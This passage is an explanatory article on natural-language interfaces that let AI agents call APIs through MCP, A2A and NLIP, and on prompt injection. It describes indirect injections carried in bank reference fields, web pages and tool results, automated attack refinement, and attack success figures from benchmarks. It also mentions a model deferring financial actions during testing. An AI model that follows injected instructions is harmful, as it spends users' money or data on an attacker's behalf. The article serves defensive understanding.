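# Natural-language interfaces to APIs for AI agents, and the prompt injection risks they create

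## APIs, language-model agents and prompt injection

A natural-language interface to an API is software that lets an AI agent use another program's functions through ordinary language. The description of the program's functions, the agent's requests, or the program's replies may be in plain English. Sometimes a second language model behind the interface carries out the request. Open standards for this communication include the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which agents use to access tools and data sources, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which agents use to delegate tasks to one another. Because a language model receives both its instructions and all other input as text, anyone who can get text in front of an agent has some chance of directing it. Security researchers call this kind of attack prompt injection.

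### APIs and schemas

An API, or application programming interface, is a set of operations that one program offers to others, with fixed names, inputs and outputs. For example, a shop's website calls a payment company's API to charge a card. In *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, Desai and Riedl (2026) call APIs a core piece of the internet's technical infrastructure and argue that APIs are one way to keep AI agents within their authority.

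A request to a bank's API to pay an electricity bill might look like this:

```
{
  "operation": "send_payment",
  "recipient": "ACME-ENERGY-0417",
  "amount": 84.50,
  "currency": "EUR",
  "reference": "Invoice 2219"
}
```

The bank also publishes a schema, a machine-checkable definition of the fields a message may contain and their types. The schema might require the amount to be a positive number and the currency to be a code from a fixed list. The bank's software checks each request against the schema before acting on it, and would reject one whose amount was "about eighty euros".

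The check covers only format. A payment to the wrong account passes as long as the account number is well formed. The reference field is free text, so almost any sentence passes. This does little harm with conventional software, which just copies the reference onto a bank statement, but a language model that reads the statement also interprets the text.

### How an agent works

A language model continues a text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its context window is the text it can take into account while doing so. Any information the model needs for a task, beyond what it learned in training, has to be in that window: the operator's standing instructions (the system prompt), the user's request, the conversation so far, and descriptions of the tools the model may use. *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), a test environment for agents that several later studies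 reuse, places the documentation of every available tool in the model's prompt. In its original tasks, those descriptions took up to 4,000 tokens, and the data took up to another 7,000.

An agent is a language model running in a loop with tools. A tool is an operation the model can request, often an API call. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay the December electricity bill, which is saved in a file.

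1. The runtime, an ordinary program that surrounds the model, puts the system prompt, the tool descriptions and the user's request into the context window.
2. The model reads the context and emits a tool call: a short piece of structured text that asks for the file by name.
3. The runtime recognises the call, checks its form and executes it.
4. The runtime adds the contents of the file to the context, and the model runs again on the longer text.
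5. The model emits a second tool call, much like the payment request above, with the amount and the recipient that it found in the file. The runtime executes that too and adds the bank's confirmation, and the model writes its answer to the user.

*Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (Hofer, Debenedetti and Tramèr, 2026) describes this cycle of reasoning, action and observation, called ReAct, as the typical design. The cycle can repeat many times, and tasks in AgentDojo chain up to 18 calls.

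The model produces text, and the runtime turns some of that text into actions on the bank account, using the user's permissions. In step 5, the recipient came from the file, so whoever wrote the file chose where the money went, as the user wanted. An agent that ignored everything it read in files could not pay the bill, which is a large part of why prompt injection is hard to prevent. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) treats the user, the model and the runtime as trusted and draws the trust boundary between the agent and the data it reads. The paper points out that the agent cannot tell from the text alone whether an adversary wrote it.

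### Direct and indirect injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not intend. In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples in which GPT-3, an OpenAI language model, was told to translate a passage but followed a contrary instruction in the passage instead. A longer prompt that warned the model about such tricks made no difference. A day later, *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3* (Willison, 2022) proposed the name and traced the weakness to developers' programs, which joined a fixed instruction and a stranger's text into a single string. The same trick could make a model reveal the developer's prompt, and within days people on Twitter were using it against a recruitment company's automated account.

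Those injections were direct, because the attacker typed them straight into the system. An indirect injection arrives in material that the model reads while working. *Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) introduced the idea and demonstrated it on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search assistant, and on the researchers' own test applications. Instructions on a web page, invisible to a human visitor, took effect when the assistant read the page on the visitor's behalf. Emails and code repositories could also carry such instructions. The user is a victim of the attack, and the attacker needs no access to the system, only the ability to write something that it will later read. The paper compared processing retrieved text to running arbitrary code.

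In the bank example, an attacker needs only to send the victim one cent with an instruction in the reference field. Weeks later, the victim asks an agent to summarise the month's transactions. The runtime fetches them and adds them to the context, including the reference text. The model may then emit a tool call that the attacker wanted, and schema validation would not catch it because every message in the sequence satisfies the schema.

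Prompt injection differs from jailbreaking, which Hofer and colleagues define as an attack typically carried out by the user to make the model produce prohibited content. The distinction between direct and indirect injection is less clear. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) treats both as one class of attack. There is a good case for this when agents call other agents, because a service may receive a request as user input even though the calling agent copied part of it from a stranger's web page. The distinction still helps identify who the attacker is and what they need to be able to write to.

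### The comparison with SQL injection

The name borrows from an older vulnerability. SQL is the language in which programs query databases, and a careless program builds its query by pasting a user's input into the middle of a command. If the input contains a quotation mark that closes the value early, the database treats the rest as a further command, which might delete a table. The standard fix is a parameterised query:

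```
select * from users where username = ?
```

The program sends the database a command containing a placeholder, and sends the username separately. The database treats whatever fills the placeholder as a value, never as a command, so the fix works without anyone having to recognise an attack.

In 2022, Willison hoped for something similar for language models, with one parameter for the instructions and others for blocks of data. One GPT-3 variant already accepted an instruction and an input separately, but text in the input could still take over the model. Four days after proposing the name "prompt injection", Willison wrote in *I don't know how to solve prompt injection* (2022) that he knew how to beat SQL injection but had no idea how to reliably beat prompt injection. In April 2023, he updated his first post to say that parameterised prompts are extremely difficult, if not impossible,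 to build on the current architecture of language models.

Separate fields do not reach the model separately. Hofer and colleagues explain that, before the model runs, software merges the system prompt, the user's request and the tool results into one sequence of tokens, in which only special markers show where each part begins. Developers can train a model to give weight to those markers, but nothing in the architecture enforces them the way a database enforces a placeholder.

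Some security engineers think the comparison with SQL injection is harmful. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 post for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C argues that it leads people with a background in web security to expect a complete fix. SQL injection became rare after a decade of breaches pushed the industry towards better defaults, but prompt injection may never become rare. The post suggests thinking of a language model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that an attacker tricks into using its own permissions on behalf of someone who lacks them. If models will always be confusable, designers should limit what a confused model can do, and should not use one where the remaining risk is intolerable.

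Beurer-Kellner and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They agree that training, careful prompting and attack detectors give no guarantees, and they doubt that a general-purpose agent can be reliably safe with the current class of models. But they think a well-designed system can stay secure even when an injection manipulates the model inside it, provided that untrusted text can never trigger a consequential action. Both positions rely on the ordinary software around the model to control which tool calls go through, which limits what the agent can do. In *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, Poireault (2026) quotes Ariel Fogel of the software-security organisation OWASP, who told an industry audience at Infosecurity Europe in June that prompt injection is still an "unresolved problem".

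### Attack success rate and utility

Researchers evaluate attacks and defences with two measures. The attack success rate is the share of attack attempts that achieve the attacker's goal. Utility is the share of legitimate tasks that a system completes, with or without a defence.

AgentDojo tests agents against prompt injection in four simulated environments (an office workspace, Slack, travel booking and banking), with a total of 97 user tasks and 27 attacker goals. Pairing every user task with every attacker goal in the same environment gives 629 test cases. After each run, ordinary code checks the state of the environment, for example to see whether a payment was made or an email was sent. Debenedetti and colleagues chose not to use a language model as the judge, since an injection that works on the agent might also work on the judge. The benchmark has two measures of utility. Benign utility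 is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack. Utility under attack is the share of test cases in which it completes the user's task, without harmful side effects, while an injection is present. The second measure also reflects attacks that fail to achieve the attacker's goal but stop the agent from completing the user's task.

A low attack success rate means little without a utility figure, because an agent that refuses every request has an attack success rate of zero. In *Render Before Reading* (2026), Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 had a rate of zero under its default prompt, but the experimenters found in the logs that it often put off financial actions when the request left details open. They had to tell the model that it had enough information to act before the test gave much evidence about its resistance to attack. Incompetence can also lower the rate.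 Debenedetti and colleagues found that the more capable models of 2024 tended to be easier to attack, plausibly because weak models often failed at the attacker's task even when the injection had worked on them.

Defences against prompt injection can also stop agents from completing ordinary tasks. Ma and colleagues tested PIGuard, a filter that screens tool results for injected instructions, and it stopped AgentDojo's standard attack completely on every model. But it also cut the share of ordinary tasks completed by a quarter to a half, because it removed harmless content that the agent needed. DRIFT, which holds the agent to a plan derived from the user's request, reduced the share of ordinary tasks Claude Haiku 4.5 completed from 70.2% to 45.6%. It did not make the standard attack less successful against that model, as the success rate was 0.3% both with and without DRIFT.

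The attack success rate also depends heavily on how hard the attacker tries. The standard attack is a fixed text. When Ma and colleagues let another language model revise the injection over six rounds, with only the success rates of earlier versions as feedback, the rate against PIGuard on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, rose from zero to 28%. If an attacker can retry freely, the chance of succeeding at least once matters more than the success rate per run. In Hofer and colleagues' tests, the best automated attack on GPT-5 succeeded in 4.7% of runs, but over four independent attempts it succeeded at least once on 30% of the task pairs.

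*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people attacked 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates from 0.5% of attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. The overall success rate depends on which attempts are counted. The 8,648 successes are 3.2% of the roughly 272,000 attempts, but 12.8% of the 67,634 that participants submitted for judging. Attackers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action they had to cause, which is more than most real attackers know, so Dziemian and colleagues regard their results as an upper bound for a single exchange. However, most scenarios also made success harder by counting an attack only if the agent's final answer gave the user no hint of it.

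Attack success also varies with how much the user's request leaves to outside content, which averages over many tasks hide. Ma and colleagues grouped user tasks this way and tested the standard attack on GPT-4o-mini with no defence. It succeeded in 87.5% of cases where the user had left the choice of action open, for example by asking the agent to do everything on a to-do list at a web address, and in 63.9% and 43.3% of cases in the two groups of more closely specified tasks. This matters for interfaces that take requests in plain language, because people who use agents mostly leave details open to avoid spelling out every action and argument.

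## How an API is wrapped so that agents can use it in plain language

The layer that gives an API a natural-language interface is called a wrapper. The API itself stays the same and still accepts only the operations and fields in its schema, so the wrapper has to turn a sentence into a valid call. Most wrappers use a language model to do this.

### From a sentence to an API call

AGNTCY's *API Bridge Agent* is an open-source wrapper that plugs into Tyk, an API gateway (a program that sits in front of a set of APIs and passes requests on to them). In one example from the wrapper's documentation, a caller asks Gmail in plain English to email a man and say that the sender accepts his offer.

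1. The text arrives at the wrapper, together with an access token for the user's Google account.
2. The wrapper infers what the caller wants and finds a service that offers it. API Bridge Agent uses semantic search for this, which compares texts by meaning instead of by shared words.
3. The wrapper selects an operation within that service, in this case the one that sends a message.
4. A language model fills in the parameters. It copies the address from the request and writes the email itself.
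5. Ordinary software calls the API and receives a structured result.
6. A language model turns the result into a plain-language reply.

The API still checks only the format of the call, so it will use the permissions of the user's token to run a badly chosen operation or send an email to the wrong person.

A wrapper can also prevent some mistakes. *Matched Capabilities, Different Behaviors* (2026), which compares MCP tools with a command line, separates choosing an action from writing it in the form the interface requires. A model can choose the right action but write it incorrectly. If the wrapper accepts free text, the calling agent only has to describe the action.

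Wrappers differ mainly in whose model chooses the operation and its values.

### Structured tools with written descriptions

In the most common design, requests stay structured and only the descriptions are in plain language. ChatGPT plugins, which OpenAI introduced in March 2023, worked this way. A developer supplied a machine-readable specification of an API and a short text that told ChatGPT when to use it. MCP tools now do the same job for many different agents. An airline might offer this one:

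```
name: change_booking
description: Moves a passenger to another flight on the same route.
  Call search_flights first to get flight numbers and extra costs.
parameters: booking, new_flight, date, seat, max_extra, currency
```

The calling agent's model reads the description, decides whether to use the tool and supplies every value, so the airline's software never has to interpret plain language.

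Developers can produce such tools automatically. *Scalable LLM Agent Tool Access in the Cloud* (2026) describes a gateway at Alibaba Cloud that reads an API's specification and compiles each operation into one MCP tool, with a name, a description and a schema. Tyk also has tooling for this, separate from AGNTCY's plugin. According to Tyk's *Natural-language interaction with your APIs (API to MCP)*, the tooling requires no changes to the API, and developers control which operations they expose.

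Some APIs have only documentation written for people. *Tool Learning in the Wild* (Shi, Gao and colleagues, 2025) presents AutoTools, a system that uses a language model to turn such documentation into callable functions. AutoTools checks each function's syntax, then has the model write test calls to see whether the function runs. The model interprets the documentation once, in advance, and produces ordinary code that developers can inspect and reuse.

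### Endpoints that accept a free-text instruction

Zapier, which connects thousands of web applications, built an early interface of this kind, the Natural Language Actions API. Zapier's changelog, *AI Actions Beta* (2023), shows the API in use by March 2023 and renamed AI Actions that November. Each action, such as posting a message to Slack, has one required field, `instructions`, which holds a plain-English request. A model guesses the values of all the other fields. It also converts values when needed, such as a channel's name to the internal ID that Slack's API requires.

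Zapier's *Using the API* notes that language models sometimes guess wrong and describes two remedies. The user can set a field in advance, which overrides any guess. If the user sets the channel to "#testing", the model still writes the message but cannot change where it goes. The caller can also ask for a preview, which returns the completed fields without executing the action. A later version, described in Zapier's *Preview Stored AI Action*, lets the caller lock a field, give a hint for the guess or restrict the choice to a list. The response shows the values the model chose.

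These designs can be combined. Asplund's *Mike Knoop, co-founder of Zapier, on Zapier's LLM-powered future* notes that Zapier's ChatGPT plugin ran on the Natural Language Actions API. ChatGPT therefore made a structured call containing a sentence, which a second model at Zapier interpreted. Zapier has since deprecated that API, and its *AI Actions* page directs developers to its MCP service.

Microsoft's *Introducing NLWeb* presented NLWeb as a simple way for publishers to let people and agents ask questions about a website's content. Shopify, Tripadvisor and Eventbrite were among the first collaborators. NLWeb's one core method, `ask`, takes a question in ordinary language and returns structured data in the vocabulary of Schema.org, a shared set of terms for things such as products, recipes and reviews. Every NLWeb site is also an MCP server, so an agent can call `ask` like any other tool.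 Adoption has been slow. Lumar's *NLWeb endpoint*, a page in a software vendor's tracker, lists NLWeb as still in early pilots more than a year after its May 2025 launch, with no substantive development since June 2026.

API Bridge Agent has three modes, which differ in how much the caller must specify. In direct mode, the caller names the exact operation, and the model only fills in its parameters. In indirect mode, the caller names a service such as Gmail, and semantic search picks the operation. In cross-API mode, the caller names neither, and the wrapper first searches for a suitable service. The same sentence works in all three modes, but each more convenient mode adds a decision that the wrapper can get wrong.

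### A service agent called as a tool

The interface can also connect the calling agent to a service agent, which has its own instructions, tools and loop. The calling agent hands over a goal and does not see how the service agent pursues it. *The Natural Language Interaction Protocol and Standard for AI Agents* (2026) describes this kind of delegation in A2A, where a task's state can indicate that the service agent needs more input. The service agent can therefore ask a question before it acts, which a single API call cannot do.

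*Agent-bridge tools*, documentation from the messaging-software company KubeMQ, shows how such an agent can look like an ordinary tool. One MCP tool lists the registered A2A agents, and others send them messages or queries. *A Survey of LLM-Driven AI Agent Communication* (Kong, Lin and colleagues, 2025) gives a more ambitious example, in which a user's agent arranges a trip by talking to the agents of hotel and train companies.

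### Moving a flight from Thursday to Friday

Suppose a passenger has a ticket from London to Lisbon for Thursday 10 December and wants to leave a day later. The passenger's travel assistant is the calling agent. It sends the airline's service agent this request:

> Please move booking QX7T4M from Thursday to Friday morning. The passenger will pay at most £60 extra.

The service agent looks up the booking, which is for a 09:30 flight, and searches for flights on Friday. The airline's API returns a 07:10 departure for £38 extra, a 10:45 for £55 and a 12:20 for £20. The model rules out the 12:20 because it does not leave in the morning. It picks the 10:45 because that is closest to the original time, and emits this call:

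```
{
  "operation": "change_booking",
  "booking": "QX7T4M",
  "new_flight": "NA218",
  "date": "2026-12-11",
  "seat": "any",
  "max_extra": 60.00,
  "currency": "GBP"
}
```

| Field | Value | Did the model choose it? |
|---|---|---|
| operation | change_booking | Yes, as the best match for "move" |
| booking | QX7T4M | No, the request gave it |
| new_flight | NA218 | Yes, from two morning flights within the limit |
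| date | 2026-12-11 | Partly: the model worked it out from "Friday" |
| seat | any | Yes, the request did not mention seats |
| max_extra and currency | 60.00 GBP | No, the request gave both |

The airline's software checks the call, makes the change and returns a structured confirmation. The service agent turns that into a reply:

> Booking QX7T4M is now on flight NA218 to Lisbon, leaving at 10:45 on Friday 11 December. The change cost £55.

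Nothing has gone wrong here, but the passenger might have preferred to leave earlier and save £17, an option the reply does not mention. The airline's website would have shown both flights.

The API can enforce only one of the two limits in the request. It has a field for the maximum extra cost, so ordinary software will refuse a change that costs £61, but it has no field for "morning". If the model had chosen the 12:20, the API would have accepted the call, and the mistake could have been found only by checking the call against the text of the request.

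With structured tools, the travel assistant's model would have seen all three flights and made the choice. It might have had calendar data showing that an early start was fine for the passenger. Zapier lets the caller's model fill in fields for the same reason. According to its documentation, that model probably has more information about the user than a short instruction can convey, so it will guess better.

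### The case for wrapping

*LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (Marro and Torr, 2026) makes the broadest argument in favour. Connecting two services normally takes custom code, and each new version of an API means more updates, testing and coordination. Many useful connections never get built because they don't seem worth the cost. A language model can match the fields in one schema to those in another and write the code that converts between them. If a company keeps its API closed, an agent can use the company's website instead. Marro and Torr expect this to make data exchange between any two services cheap, which would make it easier for users to leave dominant platforms.

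Part of the saving in integration work comes from a shared standard, whether or not it uses plain language. If 20 agents each need to reach 50 services, they could need 1,000 separate integrations. With a common protocol, each of the 70 programs needs to support it only once. Structured MCP tools already provide this benefit.

Requests written in free text can keep working after some API changes. If the airline renames the field `new_flight` to `flight_number`, a conventional program that calls the API directly will fail until someone updates it. The travel assistant can keep sending the same sentence, because the airline's own agent handles the new field. *Agentic Nesting* (2026), a proposal for connecting business software through agents, makes this argument and adds that plain language can express priorities and ambiguous requirements. It also treats the agents' conversation as a ready-made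 audit trail, which is less convincing. In the airline example, the conversation doesn't mention the 07:10 flight, so an auditor would also need the API's logs.

When a change makes a program stop working, someone is at least alerted. Marro and Torr warn that agents that tolerate the change may instead corrupt data silently, by inventing correspondences between fields or leaving out important ones. Prompts and parsing rules also become code that someone has to maintain, and users may end up locked into an agent provider instead of a platform. Marro and Torr think engineering and governance can solve all of these problems.

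### Accuracy, speed and cost

Johnson, Pain and West (2025), in *Natural Language Tools*, tested whether models choose tools more accurately when they do not have to write structured calls. They gave ten models simulated messages to a customer-service agent with seven tools and a mental-health agent with eight. In the structured condition, each model used its provider's built-in tool calling. In the list condition, it wrote brief reasoning and then the name of every tool, each followed by yes or no. A trial counted as correct only if the model selected exactly the right set of tools. Across 6,400 trials, accuracy was 69.1% with structured calls and 87.5% with the list. The list condition also used 31% fewer tokens in total, mostly because the tool definitions were shorter.

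The result is weaker evidence for free-text interfaces than the name suggests, because the yes-or-no list is itself a fixed format that a simple program can read. The method also makes the model consider every tool in turn and separates choosing tools from writing the answer, so the gain may not come from avoiding structured syntax. None of the tools had parameters, and each trial was a single exchange. In the airline example, such a trial would test whether the model picks `change_booking` but not whether it picks the right flight. Johnson and colleagues also note that their design always needs two model calls, even when no tool is relevant, and that a small change to a tool can mean revising the prompt.

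Somma, Plante and Premji (2026), in *The Remarkable Effectiveness of Providing AI Agents with Natural Language Tools*, repeated the experiment with 14 models and 8,560 trials. Accuracy was 62.3% with the list and 47.4% with structured calls, but the average hides large differences:

| Model | Structured calls | Yes-or-no list |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18.8% | 61.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.7% | 90.0% |
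| GPT-5 | 80.3% | 81.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro (partial data) | 82.1% | 48.3% |

Somma and colleagues think that heavy training on structured calls has removed the advantage for some leading models. If so, the advantage should matter even less for the models of late 2026, since neither study tested a model newer than 2025. The software that connects a model to its tools also seems to matter. Claude Sonnet 4 scored 85% with structured calls in the original study but 18.8% in the replication, and Somma and colleagues suspect the difference comes from how they accessed the model. They also report 93% fewer errors with the list (51 against 755), but two models produced 627 of the 755, and one of those has no built-in support for tool calling.

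Steiner, Peeters and Bizer (2025), in *MCP vs RAG vs NLWeb vs HTML*, came closer to comparing whole interfaces. They built four simulated online shops and gave agents 91 tasks, such as finding the cheapest offer for a product or completing a purchase, running each task with four different models. Each shop had its own structured functions and reply format when agents used MCP, while with NLWeb every shop accepted plain-language questions and replied in the Schema.org vocabulary.

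| | MCP | NLWeb |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed exactly | 62% | 64% |
| F1 score | 0.75 | 0.76 |
| Time per task | 62 s | 53 s |
| Tokens per task | about 140,000 | about 71,000 |
| Cost per task | $0.27 | $0.10 |

The F1 score gives partial credit for answers that miss some correct products or include wrong ones. Agents scored nearly the same with either interface, and higher than agents that clicked through the shops' ordinary web pages. Those agents scored 0.67 and took 291 seconds per task. NLWeb did somewhat better on vague requests (0.66 against 0.59) and slightly worse on finding the cheapest product (0.60 against 0.63).

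Plain-language questions may explain little of NLWeb's lower cost, because the shops' reply formats also differed. Both interfaces used the same search method, which matched queries to products by meaning without a second language model. The NLWeb agents also used structured MCP tools to add products to the cart and check out.

In *Agent-First Tool APIs*, Pan and Hou (2026) tested a compromise that keeps separate fields but accepts descriptions in them. To create a maintenance ticket, a conventional API might require a store's 32-digit identifier. Theirs accepts "downtown branch", searches for matching stores and, if several are plausible, returns them for the agent to choose from. It can also preview an action, check the result afterwards and suggest what to do after an error. Pan and Hou had one model, MiniMax-M2.7, attempt 50 business tasks with each kind of API.

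| | Conventional API | Agent-First API |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed | 32 of 50 (64%) | 44 of 50 (88%) |
| Errors from invented identifiers | 14 | 2 |
| Tasks that needed human help | 11 | 3 |
| API calls per task | 4.8 | 3.2 |
| Average latency | 3.1 s | 4.6 s |
| Tokens per task | 1,840 | 2,520 |

The fall in invented identifiers makes sense because the agent no longer has to supply them. But the experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from accepting descriptions. The evidence on overhead is inconsistent. Pan and Hou estimate that fewer retries save 1.3 seconds and 680 tokens per task, but in their experiment the new API was slower and used more tokens.

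The airline uses a second language model behind the interface to interpret requests, which none of these four experiments did. This adds at least one model run to fill in the parameters and usually another to write the reply, so it should be slower than a direct call. It is also likely to be less predictable. Johnson and colleagues reported that results varied 70% less with their yes-or-no list, but Somma and colleagues did not find this, and neither study tested requests that leave some values unspecified. The same request to the airline could produce the 10:45 flight one day and the 07:10 the next, with both calls valid and both reported as successful. A preview would let the travel assistant check the flight first, but would require another exchange. To be sure of getting the flight it approved, the assistant would then have to send back the exact flight number, which is a structured value.

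## The protocols that carry messages between agents and services

A protocol is a set of rules for how programs find each other, package requests and return answers. The travel assistant and the airline's program have to use the same protocol before the assistant can request a flight change. MCP, A2A and NLIP can all send messages as JSON, the notation of named fields and values in the earlier examples. They differ in how much of each message is plain language and in whose model has to interpret it.

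### Listing and calling tools with MCP

In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the airline runs a server that offers tools, and the travel assistant's runtime is the client. *Tools* (2026), part of the MCP specification, describes the exchange between them.

1. The client sends a `tools/list` request. The server returns a definition of each tool, with a name, a description and a schema for the inputs. Each input can have a description of its own.
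2. The client normally puts the definitions into the model's context.
3. The model picks a tool and supplies the values, which the client sends in a `tools/call` request.
4. The server checks the values, calls the airline's API and returns a result.
5. The client adds the result to the model's context.

This shortened request to change the flight omits the metadata and most of the arguments, which are the same as in the earlier API call:

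```
{
  "method": "tools/call",
  "params": {
    "name": "change_booking",
    "arguments": {
      "booking": "QX7T4M",
      "new_flight": "NA218"
    }
  }
}
```

The server might return:

```
{
  "content": [
    { "type": "text",
      "text": "Booking QX7T4M is now on flight NA218." }
  ],
  "structuredContent": {
    "flight": "NA218",
    "extra_cost": 55.00,
    "notice": "Bag drop closes 40 minutes before departure."
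  },
  "isError": false
}
```

The text under `content` can be anything. The values under `structuredContent` must match the tool's output schema, if it has one, so the airline can guarantee that `extra_cost` is a number. But `notice`, like the reference field in the bank example, can hold any sentence. The server should also repeat the structured result as text for older clients.

Error messages are free text too. If the assistant requests a date in the past, the server returns a written explanation of the problem. Under the specification, clients should pass such explanations to the model so that it can correct the call.

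### The July 2026 revision of MCP

MCP's main software libraries had close to half a billion downloads a month when Model Context Protocol (2026) announced the revision of 28 July. The revision removed the opening handshake between clients and servers, and the sessions that a server could keep track of. Each request now includes the protocol version and the client's identity and capabilities, so any copy of the server can answer it. A client can still begin by asking what a server supports, but does not have to.

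A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a half-finished booking, now returns an identifier called a handle, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument in the next call. According to the announcement, one advantage is that the model can see the handle and carry it from one tool to another. However, this relies on the model copying the right string, and misleading text in the context could lead it to copy the wrong one. The specification advises servers that authenticate callers to check on every call that the caller is allowed to use the handle. Without authentication, anyone who has the handle can use it, so it should be hard to guess and should expire.

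The revision also changed how a server requests missing information. The airline's server can return a result marked `input_required`, with a question and a schema for the answer, and the client then repeats the original call with the answer attached. It could ask which of Friday's two morning flights the passenger wants, for example. The question is free text, but the schema could limit the answer to the two flight numbers. An older feature called sampling, which lets a server request text from the client's model, still works but is deprecated.

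Requests sent over the web now repeat the tool's name in a header outside the message body. A gateway can use the header to stop an agent that should only search for flights from calling `change_booking`. This limits what a misled agent can do, but the gateway can't tell from the tool's name whether the arguments contain an injected instruction.

Tool definitions can also change after a client first reads them. Each tool list has a time limit for reuse, five minutes in the specification's example, and a server can notify clients that its tools have changed.

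### Delegating a task with A2A

Google published A2A in April 2025. Version 1.0 became final in March 2026, and in August the project joined MCP in the Agentic AI Foundation. *A2A v1.0*, a guide for developers (Ghumare, 2026), reduces the protocol to four objects: the agent card, the message, the task and the artifact.

The airline publishes its agent card, a JSON file, at a fixed path on its website. A shortened card might look like this:

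```
{
  "name": "Airline booking agent",
  "description": "Finds flights and changes existing bookings.",
  "supportedInterfaces": [
    { "url": "https://agents.airline.example/a2a",
      "protocolBinding": "JSONRPC",
      "protocolVersion": "1.0" }
  ],
  "skills": [
    { "id": "change-booking",
      "name": "Change a booking",
      "description": "Moves a passenger to another flight.",
      "tags": ["flights"],
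      "examples": ["Move my flight to Friday morning."] }
  ]
}
```

Ordinary software uses the address and version to connect. Another agent reads the descriptions and examples, which are free text, when deciding where to send work. Ghumare compares the examples to product copy, and a provider that wants more work has a reason to write them persuasively.

The travel assistant then sends a message. The A2A Project's *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* defines a message as one or more parts, each containing text, a file, a link or JSON data. The assistant can send the same sentence as before. It could put the request in JSON instead, but the core protocol does not define the JSON fields, so the two companies would have to agree on them separately.

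The airline's agent can reply with a message straight away or create a task, which is a unit of work with an ID and a state. The specification defines nine states, including "working", "completed", "rejected" and "input required". The agent could set the task to "input required" and ask whether the passenger prefers the 07:10 for £38 or the 10:45 for £55. The assistant would then reply with the task's ID and its choice. This takes one more exchange, but it includes the option that the passenger never saw when the airline's model chose alone.

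Once the change is made, the agent marks the task as completed and returns the confirmation as an artifact, A2A's term for a task's output. Under the specification, results should go in artifacts, and messages are for communication. This helps software tell the two apart, but it does not separate data from instructions, because artifacts and messages are built from the same kinds of parts and either can contain any text. The task's state comes from a fixed list, but the agent can attach a free-text message to it.

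Each message also has a role. The role "user" means only that the client, here the travel assistant, sent the message. The assistant may have copied part of it from a web page. If the airline's developers pass the role straight to their model, the model will receive the whole message, including the copied text, labeled as coming from the user.

A2A is designed for agents that are opaque to each other. The travel assistant sees the card, the messages, the task's state and the artifacts, but not the airline agent's model, memory, tools or plan. Companies can therefore connect agents built with different software without exposing how they work. But the assistant cannot tell what the airline's agent read before it replied. The reply may be based entirely on the booking API, or partly on a page that a stranger wrote. An MCP tool can also hide how it works, but the calling agent chooses each call,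 whereas an A2A agent may take many steps of its own between the request and the result.

### Translating plain language at each end with NLIP

Ecma International, an industry standards body, adopted NLIP in December 2025 as a set of five standards. ECMA-430 defines the messages, ECMA-431 to 433 explain how to send them over three existing transport protocols, and ECMA-434 covers security. A request to the airline can be very short:

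```
{
  "format": "text",
  "subformat": "English",
  "content": "Please move booking QX7T4M to Friday morning,
    for at most £60 extra."
}
```

Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol (NLIP)* (ECMA-430, 2025) has no counterpart to MCP's tool list or A2A's agent card. The travel assistant must already know the airline's address, and can then ask in English what the service offers. The airline replies in the same format, with a question or a confirmation. It may attach a token, a string that identifies the conversation, and the assistant must return this token unchanged.

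The `format` field must have one of six values: text, token, structured, binary, location or generic. Structured content can be JSON or program code, but every conforming program must support English text. Ecma International's *Natural Language Interaction Protocol* (2026), a presentation by the committee behind the standard, says structured text is not meant to be the main way of interacting.

Most protocols define the structure of the messages that both sides exchange, which, according to the presentation, makes APIs rigid and version upgrades difficult. NLIP instead relies on each side to translate plain language into whatever structure it uses internally. If a program sends a message that it is running locally on port 8000, one recipient might store the host and port in separate fields while another stores a single address, and neither needs to know the other's format.

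The presentation illustrates this with a service that registers agents and records whether each one is idempotent. An operation is idempotent if running it twice has the same effect as running it once, so a caller can safely retry it after a lost reply. Agent B sends the registrar a message giving its address and stating that it is idempotent. The registrar's model misreads the message and records idempotency as false. The registrar then sends the record back to B, B replies that it does support idempotency, and the registrar changes the value to true.

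The correction worked because the registrar repeated what it had understood and B noticed the mistake. ECMA-430 does not require either step. With a shared true-or-false field, the registrar would not have had to interpret anything, but B could still have filled it in wrongly. The error in the example is fairly safe because a caller would only avoid retrying, but the opposite error could make a caller repeat a payment.

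Reading a record back is a weak check when the other side does not understand it. In a companion example, Agent A is an older program with no concept of idempotency. When the registrar asks about it, A replies that it cannot interpret the message, and the registrar records idempotency as false. The registrar reads this back, again referring to idempotency, and A confirms that it is correct. Both cases in the presentation are illustrations, not test results, so they don't show how often models would misread a message or catch the error.

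### Which fields reach a model

The three protocols mostly leave developers to decide what to put in a model's context. The last two rows below describe usual or recommended practice.

| | MCP | A2A | NLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Tool list from the server | Agent card at a fixed path | No standard listing; the client can ask |
| Request | Tool name and arguments | Message made of parts | Message, mainly text |
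| Result | Text, structured data or both | Artifact or direct message | Message, mainly text |
| Typed fields | Arguments and structured results, as far as the schema limits them | Roles, task states | Message format |
| Free-text fields | Descriptions, unrestricted strings, result text, error explanations | Descriptions, skill examples, text parts, status messages | Content of text messages, labels |
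| Usually in a model's context | Tool definitions, results, error explanations | Skills, message parts, artifacts | Content of text messages |
| Usually outside it | Headers, time limits, request numbers | Addresses, login requirements | Conversation and login tokens |

An MCP server can reduce its free text considerably by using numbers and fixed lists in its schemas, although its descriptions are still free text. An A2A provider can do the same only if it agrees on a data format with its callers. NLIP also permits structured content, but using it for everything would defeat the protocol's purpose.

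### Moving from conversation to fixed formats

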